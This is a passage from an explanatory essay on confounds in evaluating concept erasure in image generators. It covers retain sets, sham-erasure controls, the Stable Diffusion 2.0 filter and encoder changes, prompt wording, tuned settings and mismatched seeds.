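With the default set, both basketball courts lost more than the football field did. With the sports set, the four courts lost only about half a point on average, compared with about 15 points with no sports in the set. Weaker removal can't explain the smaller loss, because the sports set also removed the football field most strongly. The drop in the other scenes was small, about one point on average. A gap of about 15 points is hard to dismiss, though the exact numbers may not repeat because they come from one target and one method.

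The sports set contained the same courts that the researchers then tested. Training had therefore rehearsed them, which makes it unclear what the retention test measured. *I-CARE* requires every retain set to contain all the other concepts in the task, so its main results mostly describe damage to concepts that the training was supposed to protect. Concepts left out of the retain set could fare much worse.

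Retain sets also complicate the comparison between methods. The researchers gave SPARE and MUNBa images of the concepts to keep, but gave UCE the names of concepts close to the target, as its inventors recommend. This may partly explain why UCE did less damage. It may also have weakened the link between similarity and damage, since the most similar concepts got the most protection, although concepts related to the schnauzer were still damaged.

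The size of the retain set matters as well as its content. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a test that erased Pikachu with retain sets of 0, 6, 9, 20 and 30 concepts, using six prompts for each. With no retain set, the model lost Pikachu but also much of its ability to draw other characters. As the set grew, Pikachu increasingly reappeared with a version of the method based on text vectors, while a version based on the model's internal activity kept suppressing him. A larger retain set can therefore reduce side effects partly by weakening the erasure, which brings back the problem of comparing interventions of unequal strength.

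An evaluator can separate a method's effect from that of its retain set by using the same list of concepts to protect for every method, then testing two groups of concepts, one from the list and one held out from every method. The held-out group should include close relatives of the target as well as unrelated concepts. If a method can't use a retain set, the evaluator can run the others both with and without one.

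### Damage that any training would cause

Some losses are unrelated to the concept being erased. Further training can disturb a model whatever the training is about, and any erasure may damage concepts that the base model already draws badly. If a model draws tigers less reliably after "cat" is erased, an evaluator should find out how much of that loss would have occurred with an unrelated target.

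Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test surgery, and sometimes give one group of patients a sham operation with the same anaesthetic and the same cut but no treatment. A sham erasure would use the same method, number of training steps, learning rate and retain set, but an irrelevant target. The damage specific to the real target is then

$$I_{\text{specific}}(i,j) = I(i,j) - I(\text{sham},j)$$

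If tigers lose 20 points after the erasure of "cat" and 15 after a sham, only 5 of those points are due to cats.

No published study of an image generator seems to include a complete sham erasure. Bui and colleagues used an empty prompt, but as the replacement for a real target, so they still erased something each time. Wang and colleagues come somewhat closer, reporting that damage on the Flux generator selectively affected the target's neighbours, which general damage alone wouldn't explain.

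*I-CARE*'s results also allow a rough substitute, because every concept in a group serves as a test for 99 other erasures. The evaluator can work out how much damage to expect from the average loss that an erasure causes and the average loss that a concept suffers, and subtract it:

$$I_{\text{excess}}(i,j) = I(i,j) - \bar I_{i} - \bar I_{j} + \bar I$$

$\bar I_i$ is the average damage from erasing $i$, $\bar I_j$ is the average damage to $j$, and $\bar I$ is the average over all pairs. In an invented example, erasing "cat" lowers other concepts' scores by 5 points on average, and the average over all pairs is 4. Oboes lose 20 points when "cat" is erased, but they lose 18 on average across all erasures, so their excess is only 1 point. Tigers lose 25 points but normally lose 3, so their excess is 21. Benitez Pereira and colleagues have published their results for every pair, so anyone could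 make this calculation. It might reveal a clearer link with similarity, because pooling all the pairs mixes erasures that do little damage with those that do a lot, including a few in which MUNBa left the model producing noise. However, the averages come from related concepts. In the dog task, they would include the damage that erasing any dog does to dogs in general, which a sham with an unrelated target would leave out.

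Research on language models has gone further. Anand (2026, *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*) changed facts stored in a language model and tested how it treated documents about facts that the edits hadn't touched. A model normally relies on its memory for some facts and on the document for others. After 100 edits with one aggressive training method, the spread between these cases had shrunk by about half, which looked like a side effect of editing. Anand then repeated the procedure but trained each edit toward an answer that belonged to a different fact, and the spread shrank by about the same amount. Anand concluded that the training had caused the effect and dropped that result from the main findings.

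A second control added random noise to the weights, equal in size to the changes from a real edit. At 1,000 edits, the noise had almost no effect. A researcher who used only this control might therefore not have noticed that the side effect was false, since random changes to the weights can affect a model much less than trained changes of the same size. Anand's main results, at 1,000 edits, rely mostly on comparisons with noise, so ordinary training could still explain part of them. For example, a gentler method left the model's score on a general exam unchanged but increased its errors in judging documents by about twenty times as much as the noise did.

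*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) uses another control that would be easy to copy. Alongside a language model trained to forget harmful material, the researchers trained one using only the retention part of the procedure. This control starts from the finished model, whereas the retain-only image models described earlier were trained from scratch. For steering methods, which don't change the weights, the equivalent is to steer in a random direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares language-model steering with random pushes of the same size, with directions learned from shuffled labels, and with pushes that disturb unrelated prompts as much as the real steering does. The real steering changed the intended behaviour by 0.124 on the paper's scale, and all three controls stayed near zero. An evaluator of Safe Latent Diffusion could use the same controls but measure changes on harmless prompts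 instead.

An empty prompt may be useless as a sham target for an image model, because many methods work by making the target behave like an empty prompt and would have nothing to change. In closed-form edits, the change is proportional to the distance between the target's old output and its replacement, which is zero when both are empty. An invented word is better, although the text encoder will split it into pieces that may resemble real words. The safest choice is probably to use several real but unrelated targets, each about as far from its replacement as "cat" is from its own, and average the results.

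The sham edits also have to leave the model working. When Anand applied 1,000 edits with mismatched answers through a closed-form method, they broke the model, so they were useless as a control. A different model broke under the real edits alone, and also under noise of the same size.

### A filter and a text encoder that changed together

Fortune (2022) reported that Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, made it harder to produce pictures of celebrities and adult content. A comparison that treats version 1 as the base model and version 2.0 as the treated model could mislead if it attributes every difference to the new training-data filter.

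But other things changed along with the filter. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announces a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, alongside training data filtered to remove adult content. The company had also selected the training images for their looks, and the new models could produce larger pictures. A model card hosted by Microsoft confirms the encoder and lists the filter's threshold as an estimated risk score of 0.1, which it describes as conservative.

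Users soon noticed that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a popular phrase in prompts, no longer produced images resembling the game artist's work. Many suspected that Stability AI had removed artists from the training data. According to The Decoder, the company's head, Emad Mostaque, denied this and blamed the switch of encoders. His explanation is plausible, since the old encoder came from OpenAI and had learned from different captions. But Mostaque had an obvious interest in the answer, and users couldn't check it by comparing the two releases.

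A full test needs four models, one for each combination of encoder and data. In an invented example, suppose the share of pictures that show the requested style falls from 80 to 40 percent:

| | Old encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered data | 80% | unknown |
| Filtered data | unknown | 40% |

If a model with the new encoder and unfiltered data scored 40 percent, the filter would have had no effect on the score with that encoder. If it scored 80 percent, the filter would have caused the whole loss. If it scored 90 percent, the filter would have lowered the score by 50 points, and the better encoder would have offset 10 of them. The results from the two public models are consistent with all three possibilities, and a million more images from them wouldn't show which is correct. Testing the fourth model, with the old encoder and filtered data, would show whether the filter has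 the same effect with both encoders.

Comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 2.1 also mixes the effect of filtering with other changes. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that version 2.1 brought back many of the old prompts, with "more data, training, and less restrictive dataset filtering". Both versions use OpenCLIP, so the encoder family doesn't change, but the extra data or extra training could have restored the prompts instead of the looser filter. For the same reason, the higher ethnic bias scores that Wei and colleagues found for version 2.1 than for version 1.4 can't be attributed to filtering. OpenAI's comparison of two GLIDE models was much more informative about filters, because the models had the same settings and differed only in their training data.

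### Prompt wording and tuned settings

Benitez Pereira and colleagues tested every concept with one prompt, "An image of" followed by the concept's name. To check whether the wording mattered, they took ten scenes, erased each in turn, and repeated the test with ten wordings, such as a view from the air, a scene at sunset and a place crowded with people. The average damage hardly changed, which they take as support for using one prompt.

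Averages can hide exceptions, though. After SPARE replaced "football field" with the moon, most wordings of a basketball court prompt produced courts contaminated with moons. The prompt for a crowded court produced normal sports venues, perhaps because the model's training data had no images of a crowded moon. A tester who used only that wording would have missed the damage. The researchers describe this as a single example rather than a measured effect. Evaluators can guard against this by writing several wordings before they see any results, using all of them for every model, and checking whether the damage depends on the wording.

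Choosing settings can mislead in a similar way. If a developer tries ten equally good settings on the test prompts and reports the best, and each score has an independent error of about 1 point, the winner will appear about 1.5 points better than it really is. A rival method tested once at its default settings gets no such advantage. *ConceptPrune* (2024), which erases concepts by switching off selected neurons, used different values for its two main settings depending on the concept. Developers may do the same in practice, but a fair comparison would tune the competing methods for each concept too.

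The usual remedy is to choose the settings on one group of concepts and test them on another, giving each method the same number of attempts. *How Far Can You Steer?* fixes its settings before running the controls and measures the effect on held-out examples. *I-CARE* apparently kept its five tuning concepts in the test, but with 100 concepts per task, they can't have changed the averages much.

Saha and colleagues used each method's default image size, number of denoising steps and sampler. If any of these differed from the base model's, the same seed would not have given comparable images, and part of the measured difference could have come from the settings rather than the safety method. Using the same generation settings for every model avoids this.

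### When the seeds didn't match after all

After generating the images of people and scenes, Benitez Pereira and colleagues discovered that the base and erased models had used different seeds. Repeating the work would have taken too much computing time, so they corrected the error only for dog breeds. They warn that the mismatch made their measurements noisier, especially the two that compare images directly.

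Mismatched seeds make the average difference in CLIP score less precise without biasing it. This loss of precision matters when there are only four images per concept.

The researchers presumably compared all the erased models with the same four base images of each concept. If the base model happened to generate four unusually good abbeys, abbeys would seem to get worse after every erasure, and an evaluator might mistake them for a fragile concept. Matching seeds would cancel out much of this luck.

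The error does more harm to measures such as SSIM that compare two pictures directly, because a new seed alone would register as a large change. The study found that famous people suffer more interference than obscure ones. The researchers illustrate this with each person's worst SSIM score across all 100 erasures, so the difference shown may partly reflect how much the model's pictures of famous people vary between seeds. In the caption to another example, which shows pictures of people before and after the erasure of Tony Blair, they write that the layout changed considerably although the seeds were the same. By their own account of the error, the seeds in that task were different, which probably explains the change.

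The correction also created a new confound. Benitez Pereira and colleagues had left dog breeds without equalization to see what equalization achieved in the other two tasks. But dog breeds also became the only task with correct seeds. If the results for dogs differ from those for people, the cause could be equalization, the seeds, or the difference in subject matter.

The seed error probably doesn't explain why similarity predicted damage so badly. Mismatched seeds add noise, which weakens correlations, so dog breeds, which had the right seeds, should have been the most predictable. Yet the most similar concept was among the five most damaged more often for scenes, which had the wrong seeds, than for dogs. Rerunning the dog task with deliberately mismatched seeds would show how much the error reduces predictability, and would need no new erasures.
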